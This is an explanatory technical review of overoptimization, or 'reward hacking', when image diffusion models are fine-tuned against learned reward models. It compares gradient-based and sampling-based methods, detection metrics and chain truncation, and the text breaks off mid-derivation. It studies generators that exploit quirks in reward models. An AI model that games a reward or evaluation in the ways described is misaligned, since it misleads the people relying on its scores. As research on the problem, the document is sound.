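# Slowing overoptimization in gradient-based reward fine-tuning

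## What is gradient-based reward fine-tuning, and what is overoptimization?

Gradient-based reward fine-tuning adapts a pretrained image or video generator so that its outputs score higher on a reward model, a learned function that stands in for human judgement. Because the reward model is a neural network, one can compute how its score would change with each pixel of a generated image. Gradient-based methods carry that information back through the generator and adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) introduced ReFL, the first such method for text-to-image diffusion models. Later the same year, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol et al., 2023) introduced DRaFT, and *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal et al., 2023) introduced AlignProp.

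Overoptimization is the stage of training when the score keeps rising but the images get worse, stray from the prompt or start to look alike. Many papers call it reward hacking.

### How the generator makes an image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In pretraining, developers add varying amounts of noise to real images and train a network to predict the noise they added. To make a new image, the sampler draws an array of pure Gaussian noise, $x_T$, and then calls the network many times. At step $t$ the network takes in the current array $x_t$, the prompt $c$ and the step number, and predicts the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$. Removing that noise gives a rough guess at the finished image:

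$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the fixed proportions of image and noise at that step. The sampler then mixes a smaller share of the predicted noise back in, $x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\epsilon_\theta$, and repeats until it reaches $x_0$. This rule, called DDIM, uses no randomness beyond the starting noise; other samplers add a little fresh noise at each step. The sequence of steps, often 25 to 50 long, is called the sampling chain. In Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of the early experiments, the chain runs on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder turns the last array into pixels.

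Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX are flow-matching models. Their network predicts a velocity along the straight line between an image and noise, and the sampler follows this velocity in small steps: $x_{i-1} = x_i - (\sigma_i - \sigma_{i-1})\,v_\theta(x_i, \sigma_i, c)$, in the notation of *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026). The difference from diffusion models matters little for fine-tuning, because both kinds of sampler are a long chain of calls to one network with the same weights, and the whole chain is differentiable.

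The network takes the prompt $c$ as an extra input at every step. Samplers usually amplify the prompt's effect with classifier-free guidance. They run the network with and without the prompt, then extrapolate from the prediction without it past the prediction with it. The prompt affects the image only through the network, so if fine-tuning makes the network insensitive to $c$, the image no longer depends on the prompt.

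### What a reward model scores

Most reward models learn from pairs of images made for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) states in its current form. If $r(x,c)$ is the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, the probability that a person prefers $x_w$ to $x_l$ is

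$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-[\,r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c)\,]\right)}$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. An image that scores one point higher than another then has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The formula constrains only differences in score, and the data constrain those differences only for the kinds of images that people compared. For other kinds of images, the network extrapolates. The network also scores each image separately, so a generator that returned the same attractive picture a thousand times would receive the full score every time.

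Four reward models recur in the experiments: the LAION aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2. All four start from CLIP or BLIP, networks pretrained to relate images to text. Unlike the others, the LAION predictor was trained on ratings from 1 to 10 and ignores the prompt. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues trained PickScore on the choices of people using a free web app (*Pick-a-Pic*, 2023). HPSv2 comes from Wu, Hao and colleagues (*Human Preference Score v2*, 2023).

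| Reward model | Human judgements | Starting network | Uses the prompt | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 176,000 ratings | CLIP | No | Prabhudesai and colleagues |
| ImageReward | 136,892 compared pairs, hired annotators | BLIP | Yes | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | 583,747 training examples, web-app users | CLIP-H | Yes | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 choices, hired annotators | CLIP-H | Yes | Wu and colleagues |

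None of these predicts an individual preference very well, partly because people disagree. PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human annotators and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, which is true only in a narrow sense because the annotators did not know what the user had in mind. HPSv2 reached 83.3% on its own test set but 65.7% on ImageReward's, where two people agree at about the same rate. PickScore also sometimes scored the prettier image above the one that fitted the prompt, so training a generator on it can reward prettiness over fit to the prompt.

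### Two ways to estimate the gradient

Write $\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T)$ for the image that weights $\theta$ produce from prompt $c$ and starting noise $x_T$. The objective is the average reward of the sampled image:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\left[\, r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c) \,\right]$$

The pathwise estimator treats the image as a differentiable function of the weights and applies the chain rule:

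$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} r(x_0, c)\right]$$

The computer runs the sampler forward, scores the image, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. It then passes that gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps, from last to first, adding up each step's contribution to the weight update.

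The score-function estimator never differentiates the reward. It treats each denoising step as a random draw from a Gaussian whose mean the network sets, and it weights the gradient of the log-probability of those draws by the reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x_0, c) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) \right]$$

("Score" here is a statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability and is unrelated to the reward.) Chains that ended in a good image become more probable. DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO, the main sampling-based methods, build on this idea.

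The score-function estimator needs only a number for each image, which can come from a person or a non-differentiable program. It also needs randomness at each step, so sampling-based methods have to turn a deterministic flow sampler into a stochastic one. The pathwise estimator works with a deterministic sampler but needs a differentiable reward. To reward images that compress well, Clark and colleagues had to rewrite the JPEG algorithm in a differentiable form. Such a rewrite may be impractical when the reward comes from a physical simulation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) points out that one must then first fit a differentiable model to the simulator's results. This replaces an accurate reward with a learned one.

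With a stochastic sampler and a smooth reward, the two estimators have the same average but differ in how noisy they are. Suppose the "image" is a single number $x = \theta + \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is $ax$. The pathwise estimate is exactly $a$ for every sample. The score-function estimate is $a(\theta+\epsilon)\epsilon/\sigma^2$, which also averages $a$ but has a variance of at least $2a^2$. The gap widens for real images, which have hundreds of thousands of dimensions. For example, Clark and colleagues raised LAION aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO did.

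Gradient-based fine-tuning can exploit a reward model's quirks with the same precision. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion so that an image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. Because the classifier relied on texture, the mice acquired cat-like texture but kept their shape. The reward went up even though nobody would have called the result a cat.

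### Fitting the chain into memory

Backpropagation requires storing the intermediate results of every layer at every step of the chain. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion with one image at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, so Prabhudesai and colleagues calculated that a chain of 50 steps would take about 1 TB. They reduced this with two existing techniques.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices beside them. A layer that computed $W_0x$ now computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. This cut the number of trained parameters from 800 million to about 800,000 and halved the memory, to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing keeps only a few intermediate results from the forward pass (in DRaFT, the input to each denoising step) and recomputes the others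 during the backward pass. It reduced memory from 512 GB to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU, but roughly doubled the compute for each training step.

Generators have since grown larger, and Wang and colleagues still treat storing the full chain's activations as infeasible for current models. They also stress a problem that checkpointing doesn't solve, which is that the backward pass multiplies together one matrix of derivatives per step, and over many steps the product can grow or shrink exponentially. This is one reason most methods carry the gradient through only part of the chain.

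### When the score and the images part company

A learned reward is reliable, at best, on images like those that people judged, and fine-tuning moves the generator away from them. Uehara and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the generator drifting into regions the preference data never covered, where the predicted reward is high but the real one is low. They add that if the reward function were accurate, the main concern would be the amount of computation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as scores increasing while people judge the images to be worse.

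Training often starts well. When Clark and colleagues optimized the aesthetic score on 45 animal prompts, the pictures improved at first, but every method they tried then converged on very similar high-reward images, a problem called diversity collapse. Randomly disabling parts of the reward network during training, even at a rate of 95%, did not prevent it.

Semantic collapse is the loss of the prompt's content. In an extreme case, Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the full chain, and within two epochs the model produced the same image for every prompt. A milder case occurred when DRaFT rewarded images that compress badly. The images filled with fine texture and lost their subject matter, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

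Other failures affect how the image looks. DRaFT models trained on HPSv2 made more colourful and less photographic pictures, and a model trained on three rewards at once added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. These tendencies come from the reward at least as much as from the optimizer. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used sampling-based training on a different generator, Janus-Pro, and training on HPSv2 again produced oversaturated images. Under every reward they tried, they also found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, once, a human body merged with a bear's head. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also reports unrequested garbled text.

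Clark and colleagues saw a benefit in this, because a fast optimizer quickly exposes the gaps in a reward model, and people have to find those gaps before they can repair them. That is a fair point, provided people can tell when the images have gone wrong.

### How researchers detect it

The easiest way to check for overoptimization is to score outputs with a held-out reward model, one that training did not optimize for. If the optimized score rises while the held-out score falls, something is probably wrong. Clark and colleagues trained on HPSv2 while tracking PickScore, and called this an approximate measure.

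Reward models share errors. HPSv2 and PickScore both start from CLIP-H, and HPSv2 and ImageReward both use prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by Stable Diffusion users. Hong and colleagues tested for one shared error with 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with obvious structural faults. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 42% and ImageReward in 68%, where chance is 50%. When they trained with HPSv2, the aesthetic score also rose while measures of composition and fidelity to the prompt fell, so anyone using the aesthetic predictor as the held-out check would have judged the training a success.

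Even when training on one reward raises another, the gain is hard to interpret. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.2695 on HPSv2. DRaFT training on PickScore alone raised this to 0.2875, while training on HPSv2 itself raised it to 0.3467. The smaller gain presumably comes partly from better images and partly from features that both reward models score highly regardless of quality, but the score doesn't show how much each contributes. A rising held-out reward is therefore only weak evidence against overoptimization, though a falling one is good evidence of it.

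Diversity has to be measured separately because the reward models score one image at a time. Researchers usually generate several images per prompt from different starting noise and average the distance between pairs. LPIPS computes that distance from the internal features of a vision network, calibrated to human judgements of similarity. DreamSim, a later metric, gives more weight to layout and content. Both can detect a collapse in diversity, but neither measures quality, and images can differ in ways that add no value. When Clark and colleagues added LPIPS distance to the reward, variety within a batch increased, but the aesthetic score fell and the images became overly stylized.

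FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images by passing both through a vision network and measuring how far apart the means and covariances of their features are. Recall is the share of a reference set that falls close to some generated image, so it drops when the generator stops producing part of its former range. With the base model's images as the reference, both measure drift. But successful fine-tuning also causes drift, and a generator that stopped producing the ugliest tenth of its images would lose recall. FID is not a reliable measure of quality either. Using ordinary photographs as the reference, Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.09 between FID and human preference across six generators, and Kirstain and colleagues found −0.900 across nine, meaning that people tended to prefer the models with worse FID scores. FID also ignores the prompt.

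The remaining option is human raters, whose judgement the reward was supposed to represent. They are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Xu and colleagues' trained annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. The comparison format also affects what raters can detect. Prabhudesai and colleagues collected 500 responses per question, and raters preferred AlignProp's image quality to Stable Diffusion's 79.2% of the time. But those raters compared a few images for one prompt at a time, and a generator can win every such comparison while its outputs across prompts converge on one look. Some drift is not visible in a single image, so *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* places each output beside the frozen base model's image for the same prompt.

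## Do gradient-based methods overoptimize faster than sampling-based ones?

"Faster" can mean two things here. A method may spoil its images after fewer weight updates, fewer reward queries (images sent to the reward model for a score) or fewer hours. Or it may have spoiled them more by the time it reaches a given proxy reward. Write $Q$ for true quality, $R$ for the proxy reward and $n$ for the number of updates. Then

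$$\frac{dQ}{dn} = \frac{dQ}{dR}\cdot\frac{dR}{dn}$$

The quality lost per update equals the quality lost per point of reward multiplied by the reward gained per update. So a method that raises the reward 200 times faster will degrade its images 200 times sooner, even if it loses the same amount of quality per point of reward as a slower method.

A method for slowing overoptimization can act on either factor. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the loss per update, but the model may then pass through the same states at half the speed, producing the same pictures at an aesthetic score of 8 a few hours later. This mainly helps someone who might otherwise stop training too late. A method that reduces the loss at equal reward gives better pictures at that score. One can also hold drift fixed instead of reward. Drift is the distance of the fine-tuned model from the base model, usually expressed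 as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### Why the reward gradient is so much faster

The earlier example, in which an "image" was a single number, extends to $d$ dimensions. Let $x = \theta + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each coordinate, and let the reward be $a\cdot x$. The average reward rises fastest when $\theta$ moves in the direction $a$. The pathwise gradient is $a$ for every sample.

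The score-function estimate from one sample, after subtracting the average reward $a\cdot\theta$ as a baseline, is $g = (a\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon$. Its average is also $a$. To find how widely it scatters, rotate the axes so that $a$ points along the first one:

$$\mathbb{E}|g|^2 = |a|^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon_1^2(\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \epsilon_d^2)\right] = |a|^2\,(3 + d - 1) = (d+2)\,|a|^2$$

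(The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable.) Subtracting $|a|^2$, the squared length of the average, leaves a total variance of $(d+1)|a|^2$.

For a 512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion's sampler works on an array of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. With $d$ = 16,384, the noise in a one-sample estimate is typically 128 times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 89.6 degrees away from the right direction. Reducing the noise to the length of the gradient would require averaging estimates from about 16,000 images, while the pathwise estimator needs only one image.

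The difference in noise is smaller in actual training, because real rewards are curved, so the pathwise gradient also varies from image to image, and because the noise in score-function estimators can be reduced. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual methods, which include subtracting a baseline and averaging over several images per prompt, though the latter requires proportionally more sampling. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm that DDPO uses, also makes several updates from each batch of images. It corrects for the images having come from a slightly older model, and it clips the objective to remove the incentive to change the probability of a sampled step too much.

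In the same calculation, sampling-based methods have no advantage when the loss is compared at equal reward. Since the two estimators have the same average, they follow the same path when the steps are small enough, and they reach any given reward with the same images. With larger steps, noise adds random movement to the score-function path. After $n$ steps, the squared length of this random movement is $(d+1)/n$ times that of the useful movement. The two are equal at 16,385 steps, where the sampling-based run has on average twice the pathwise run's KL divergence from the base for the same expected reward.

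Suppose that part of $a$ reflects real quality and the rest is a quirk of the reward model. Both estimators then move along the two parts in the same proportion, so at equal reward they have exploited the quirk equally. If gradient-based methods exploit the quirk more at equal reward in practice, the cause must be something the linear example leaves out, such as the curvature of the reward, the choice of sampler, or backpropagating through only part of the chain.

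### The comparisons of 2023

Both founding papers on full-chain backpropagation used DDPO as their main baseline. On 45 animal prompts, Clark and colleagues found DRaFT more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 reward queries to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4. The DDPO team provided the DDPO figures because a bug had affected the results in their original paper. The comparison measures only how fast the reward rose, so it gives a very large value for that factor in the product and no value for the other.

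Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained each for 100 epochs on the aesthetic score with one set of animals, then tested on animals not used in training. AlignProp averaged 8.71, DDPO 6.82 and the base model 5.64. On HPSv2, whose scores they apparently multiply by ten, AlignProp's test score was 3.32, DDPO's 2.93 and the base model's 2.86. With the same four GPUs and batch size, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 on the training prompts in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

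The target of 2.8 was only slightly above the base model's score of 2.74 on those prompts. AlignProp eventually reached 3.30 and DDPO reached 2.87, so the timing covers about a tenth of AlignProp's total gain and nearly half of DDPO's. The ratio of nearly 30 therefore describes the very beginning of training, well before overoptimization is likely to be a concern.

In the human study by Prabhudesai and colleagues, raters preferred AlignProp to DDPO 82.4% of the time for image quality and 63.6% of the time for fit to the prompt. But the two models were at very different rewards, and DDPO had barely moved from the base model. The result therefore shows that AlignProp had not passed its peak in quality by much, if at all, but not which method would produce better images at the same reward. AlignProp also carries the gradient back through a random number of steps in each update, as a safeguard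 against the collapse that followed full backpropagation.

### Where the suspicion of reward gradients comes from

Many researchers hold that gradient-based methods are worse in the stronger sense, because the reward model's gradient directly exposes its weaknesses. Hong and colleagues (2026) mention this idea as a hypothesis and credit it to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024). Others had already stated it more firmly. According to *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025), first-order optimization, which uses gradients of the reward, is generally more efficient but "carries a higher risk of reward hacking". The paper cites a textbook on numerical optimization for the efficiency claim but nothing for the risk.

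Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest and MIT called this a hypothesis. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with 1.5 million prompts from DiffusionDB, using their own version of DDPO and several competing methods. They ran each method until its reward levelled off, except for one that diverged. They then scored the images with an aesthetic predictor that none of the methods had optimized, and paid people to compare the images. The ranks below are among five fine-tuning methods.

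| Model | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human rank | Hours to converge | Trained on pretraining images too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.170 | 5.783 | – | – | – |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 | 8.4 | No |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 | 6.9 | Yes |
| Sampling-based method of Zhang and colleagues | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 | 12.1 | Yes |

DRaFT did worse than the sampling-based method at almost the same final ImageReward. Its aesthetic score fell below the base model's, while the sampling-based method's rose. Raters even ranked DRaFT below a model with an ImageReward of only 0.438, which Zhang and colleagues had trained on the base model's own images, giving more weight to those with high rewards. ReFL's images were full of excessive detail and high-frequency noise.

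However, this comparison has a serious confound. To prevent overoptimization, Zhang and colleagues added the original denoising objective to their reinforcement learning, so the model kept training on real images while being optimized for the reward. When they removed this objective, the model produced grainy artifacts and less realistic photographs after the same number of iterations. DRaFT, the gradient-based method, had no such term, and its only safeguard against overoptimization was truncation.

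The aesthetic scores are also doubtful because Zhang and colleagues seem to have used the same aesthetic predictor to select the real images and to evaluate the methods. The real images came from a collection of 12 million that they had filtered to keep those scoring above 6, so any method that kept training on these images would tend to score well. Raters put ReFL fourth even though it had the denoising term, which is some evidence that gradient-based methods overoptimize faster. But ReFL's ImageReward of 1.290 was far higher than any other method's, and a sampling-based method might have looked just as bad at that score.

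The speed gap of 2023 almost disappeared in this experiment. The sampling-based method converged in about 1,000 steps of 2,048 images and DRaFT in about 4,000 steps of 384, or roughly 2.0 million images against 1.5 million. Their training times in hours differed by less than a factor of 1.5. Large batches average out much of the noise in the score-function estimate, while DRaFT's memory needs limited it to small batches. These are times to convergence on a broad set of prompts, and their ratio need not match that of the times to reach a fixed score on 45 animals, but they are a reason not to assume that the factor of 200 holds in other settings.

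### What could make the gradient itself harmful

Gradient-based methods could plausibly overoptimize faster because they can exploit fine detail in the reward. The reward can be pictured as a smooth trend that tracks quality, plus fine ripples that are accidents of the reward network. A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise into one exact image, and the pathwise gradient at that image includes the slope of the ripple there. A sufficiently flexible generator can then push each image to the top of its nearest ripple. A sampling-based method adds noise that the generator does not control, so it optimizes the reward averaged over a small neighbourhood, where the ripples largely cancel.

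*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the ordinary reward gradient with the gradient of a flattened version of the reward model and reports less reward hacking. The best reported results came from flattening in input space and parameter space together. This gives some support to the idea that sharp local features of the reward contribute to reward hacking.

On this account, the protection comes from noise in the sampler rather than from not using the reward gradient, so a gradient-based method with an equally noisy sampler would also average over the ripples. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT performed similarly with a stochastic sampler and with DDIM, but they were describing performance in general, not how soon the images degraded. Averaging over ripples also doesn't remove broad defects in the reward. HPSv2's bias toward saturated colour is a wide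 slope rather than a ripple, and Hong and colleagues got oversaturated images without using any reward gradient.

Gupta and colleagues cite a theoretical result that reinforcement learning on a model's own current outputs tends to keep it close to the base model, even without a KL penalty. DDPO and DRaFT both train on images that the current model has just generated. If training on its own outputs is what keeps a model near the base, both kinds of method should benefit, so the result would not favour DDPO over DRaFT.

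### Comparisons without a brake on either side

A fair test would use the same base model, reward, prompts and regularization (or none) for both kinds of method, and compare quality at matched rewards. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, came much closer to this than Zhang and colleagues had. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ReFL, DRaFT and DDPO, without regularization and with three random seeds, and tracked prompt alignment and diversity as the target reward rose. They measured alignment with held-out reward models such as ImageReward, and diversity with LPIPS and DreamSim.

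With the aesthetic score as the target, ReFL and DRaFT reached high rewards, but their alignment and diversity dropped sharply. DDPO's reward climbed more slowly and never reached a comparable level, yet its diversity also collapsed quickly, so it gained less reward for the diversity it lost. The alignment comparison is less informative because DDPO never reached the rewards at which ReFL and DRaFT lost the most alignment. A method can evidently use the reward gradient and still lose alignment and diversity slowly. With HPSv2 as the target, the method that Kang and colleagues propose, which combines the reward gradient with a KL penalty, kept the best alignment and diversity at equal rewards.

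In one of the same paper's tests, the aesthetic predictor was a black box that each method could query only a limited number of times. PPO, here with a KL penalty, used the queried scores directly. SEIKO, a gradient-based method that also has a KL penalty, fitted a differentiable model to the scores and backpropagated through it. PPO reached an aesthetic score of 6.63, and two variants of SEIKO reached 7.49 and 7.80.

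The ImageReward scores were −1.35 for PPO and −1.08 and −1.69 for the two variants of SEIKO, so PPO lost about as much alignment while gaining much less reward. PPO kept more diversity, with an average DreamSim distance of 0.44 against 0.32 and 0.24, but that would be expected at a lower reward. With three seeds and standard deviations of about 1 on ImageReward, the alignment figures are too noisy to rank the methods, but they give reason to doubt that the sampling-based method had any large advantage.

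### Collapse under PPO and GRPO

Most recent sampling-based work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO. For each prompt the model generates a group of images with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each image receives an "advantage",

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes images with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. As the images in a group become more alike, their rewards do too, but dividing by the standard deviation scales the remaining differences back up to the usual size. The pressure towards the highest-reward images in the group therefore does not fade as variety disappears. Gupta and colleagues omit this division from their method, citing evidence from language models that performance can improve without it.

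In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 with PickScore as the reward, and the models collapsed into repeating similar subjects in similar compositions. They also estimated the region of DreamSim feature space that the generated images occupied during GRPO training, and found that it shrank steadily throughout.

Their explanation is that the model learns only from what it generates. As soon as it shifts slightly towards a high-reward region, it samples from that region more often. Other kinds of images become rare and then stop appearing, after which no update can bring them back. A KL penalty, if there is one, has the same limitation, since training estimates it from the model's own samples.

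Gradient-based methods also train on the model's current images, so they share this weakness. The pathwise gradient changes each image towards a nearby one with a higher score, whereas GRPO shifts probability from some of its sampled images to others. Selecting among samples in this way tends to reduce diversity, which may be why DDPO's diversity fell so early in the experiments of Kang and colleagues. This is a guess, since no one seems to have isolated the effect.

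Zhang and colleagues' successful model also lost diversity. They measured how far the skin tones in its pictures of people were from an even distribution over four categories, where 0 is perfectly even. The score rose from 0.567 for the base model to 0.659 after training on ImageReward. They describe this as a drastic drop in skin-tone diversity, and it happened despite the denoising term. Raters comparing two images for one prompt would hardly notice this loss.

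Quality can decline along with diversity. Hong and colleagues used Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token and has no denoising chain to differentiate. When they trained its smaller version on HPSv2, scores on other measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of roughly 3,000 planned. For the larger version, a language model's average rating of the images fell from 0.547 to 0.4745 for realism but rose from 0.5528 to 0.6530 for aesthetics. Under the same reward, the smaller version's realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.4515, perhaps because it started so low. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) also reports reward hacking in its baselines.

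Sampling-based methods decline more slowly per query, often by a wide margin. At equal reward, however, the evidence that they produce better images comes mainly from an experiment in which the methods had unequal safeguards against overoptimization, and they may have no advantage in diversity. Their slower decline is therefore a less attractive target than it sounds for anyone who wants to slow a gradient-based method down.

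### The optimum that all of them share

Collapse under such different methods suggests a common cause, and Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that there is one. Suppose that a generator could represent any distribution $p(x|c)$ of images for a prompt $c$, and that training maximizes the average reward and nothing else. The best distribution is then a point mass:

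$$p^*(x \mid c) = \delta(x - x^*), \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x r(x, c)$$

The optimal generator makes the single highest-scoring image, $x^*$, every time. This follows because an average cannot exceed the maximum. Any probability placed on an image that scores less than $x^*$ lowers the average, so moving that probability to $x^*$ always raises it. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal, but the optimum still lacks diversity unless very many images tie.

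This argument does not depend on the optimizer, so it applies equally to DRaFT, ReFL, DDPO and GRPO when they have no penalty. It also holds for any reward model. If the reward ignores the prompt, as the LAION aesthetic predictor does, then $x^*$ is the same for every prompt, and the ideal generator always makes that one picture.

The lemma also explains why Clark and colleagues could not prevent collapse by randomly disabling parts of the reward network. The reward averaged over the random choices is still a fixed function with its own maximum.

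Clark and colleagues saw reward hacking as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. Jena and colleagues reply that it is an unavoidable result of maximizing expected reward. Each explanation fits a different failure. Diversity collapse results from the maximization itself. Even a perfect scorer of single images would have a highest-scoring image, and a generator that maximized its average score would make only that image. The image would be excellent, but no improvement to such a scorer could restore diversity. Extra limbs and garish colours, however, appear because the reward model gives high scores to images that people dislike, so a better reward model would reduce them.

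The lemma describes the endpoint of optimization, but not whether a real network reaches it, how long that takes, or what the network loses first. Jena and colleagues point out that a network with limited parameters may be unable to represent the point mass, although their own models lost much of their diversity even when they trained only LoRA weights. They trained all of these models using DRaFT with the gradient from the last sampling step, so their experiments cannot show whether another optimizer would have followed a better path.

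The route to the optimum can affect how much variety is left if training stops early. Let the image again be a single number and the reward $-x^2$, so that the optimum is a point mass at 0. A generator that always produces $x = 0.5$ has an average reward of −0.25, and so does one that draws $x$ from a Gaussian centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.5. Both can go on to reach the optimum, where they will be identical, but if training stops at −0.25, only the Gaussian generator still produces a range of outputs.

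These differences occur in practice, even between methods of the same family. When Liu and colleagues added diversity incentives to GRPO, their models were 3.88% to 81.42% more diverse than competing models at matched alignment scores.

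## Does backpropagating through only the last sampling steps help?

Most methods send the reward gradient back through only the last K sampling steps, where K is the truncation length, or through a few selected steps, instead of the whole chain. This saves memory, and Prabhudesai and colleagues also recommend it as protection against overoptimization, but there is little evidence that it helps with that. Researchers have often measured how K affects the proxy reward, and the two founding papers got nearly opposite results for K = 1. Researchers have rarely measured how K affects quality at a given reward.

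### Where each method cuts the chain

Sampling steps count down, so the last one turns $x_1$ into $x_0$. The stop-gradient operation, written $\text{sg}$, returns its input unchanged, but backpropagation treats the result as a constant. To backpropagate through only the last $K$ steps, a program replaces $x_K$ with $\text{sg}(x_K)$. The sampler still produces the same image, but the steps before $x_K$ don't contribute to the weight update.

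Full backpropagation has no stop-gradient, so K is 50 in a 50-step chain. DRaFT-K puts one at $x_K$. In the shortest version, DRaFT-1, the sampler runs 49 steps as usual and the gradient covers only the last one:

$$x_0 = \frac{\text{sg}(x_1) - \sigma_1\,\epsilon_\theta(\text{sg}(x_1), c, 1)}{\alpha_1}, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c)$$

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets more training signal out of each image. It adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, denoises it again with one network call, and adds the reward gradient of the result to $g$. Clark and colleagues found that doing this twice per image made training about twice as fast as with DRaFT-1 and added about 10% more computation.

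ReFL picks a random step $t$ near the end of the chain, among the last 20 of 50 in the version Clark and colleagues tested. It stops the gradient at $x_t$, computes the rough guess $\hat{x}_0$ directly from $x_t$, and scores that guess instead of a finished image. The gradient passes through a single network call, as in DRaFT-1, but the call can come up to 20 steps before the end. If $t$ is always 1, the two methods are identical.

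AlignProp draws K uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues were worried that a fixed K would favour short-range effects, and they cite earlier work on recurrent networks in which random truncation lengths removed this bias. But removing the bias also requires scaling up the contributions that are often cut off, and AlignProp's formula has no such factor. A step that lies $k$ steps from the end contributes only when K is at least $k$, so its average weight is roughly $1 - k/50$. On average, AlignProp therefore follows the full gradient but gives earlier steps less weight, so that a step 40 places from the end gets about a fifth of its true weight.

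DRTune, a 2024 method from some of the researchers behind HPSv2, cuts the chain in a different place. According to the account in Wang and colleagues, it stops the gradient at the input of every network call and trains on a few steps scattered along the chain, then jumps to a clean guess from a late step, much as ReFL does. For a flow-matching model with step sizes $h_i$, the scattered steps $A$ contribute a plain sum:

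$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = -\sum_{i \in A} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta}$$

Early steps can receive a gradient this way, but the sum leaves out an indirect effect. Changing an early step also changes the network's input, and therefore its output, at every later step.

### Why long chains misbehave

Let the "image" be a single number again, and let each step compute $x_{t-1} = a\,x_t + \theta$ with the same $\theta$ throughout. A change in $\theta$ at the last step passes straight into $x_0$. The same change made $k$ steps earlier arrives multiplied by $a^k$. Carrying the gradient back through K steps therefore gives

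$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} a^k = \frac{a^K - 1}{a - 1}$$

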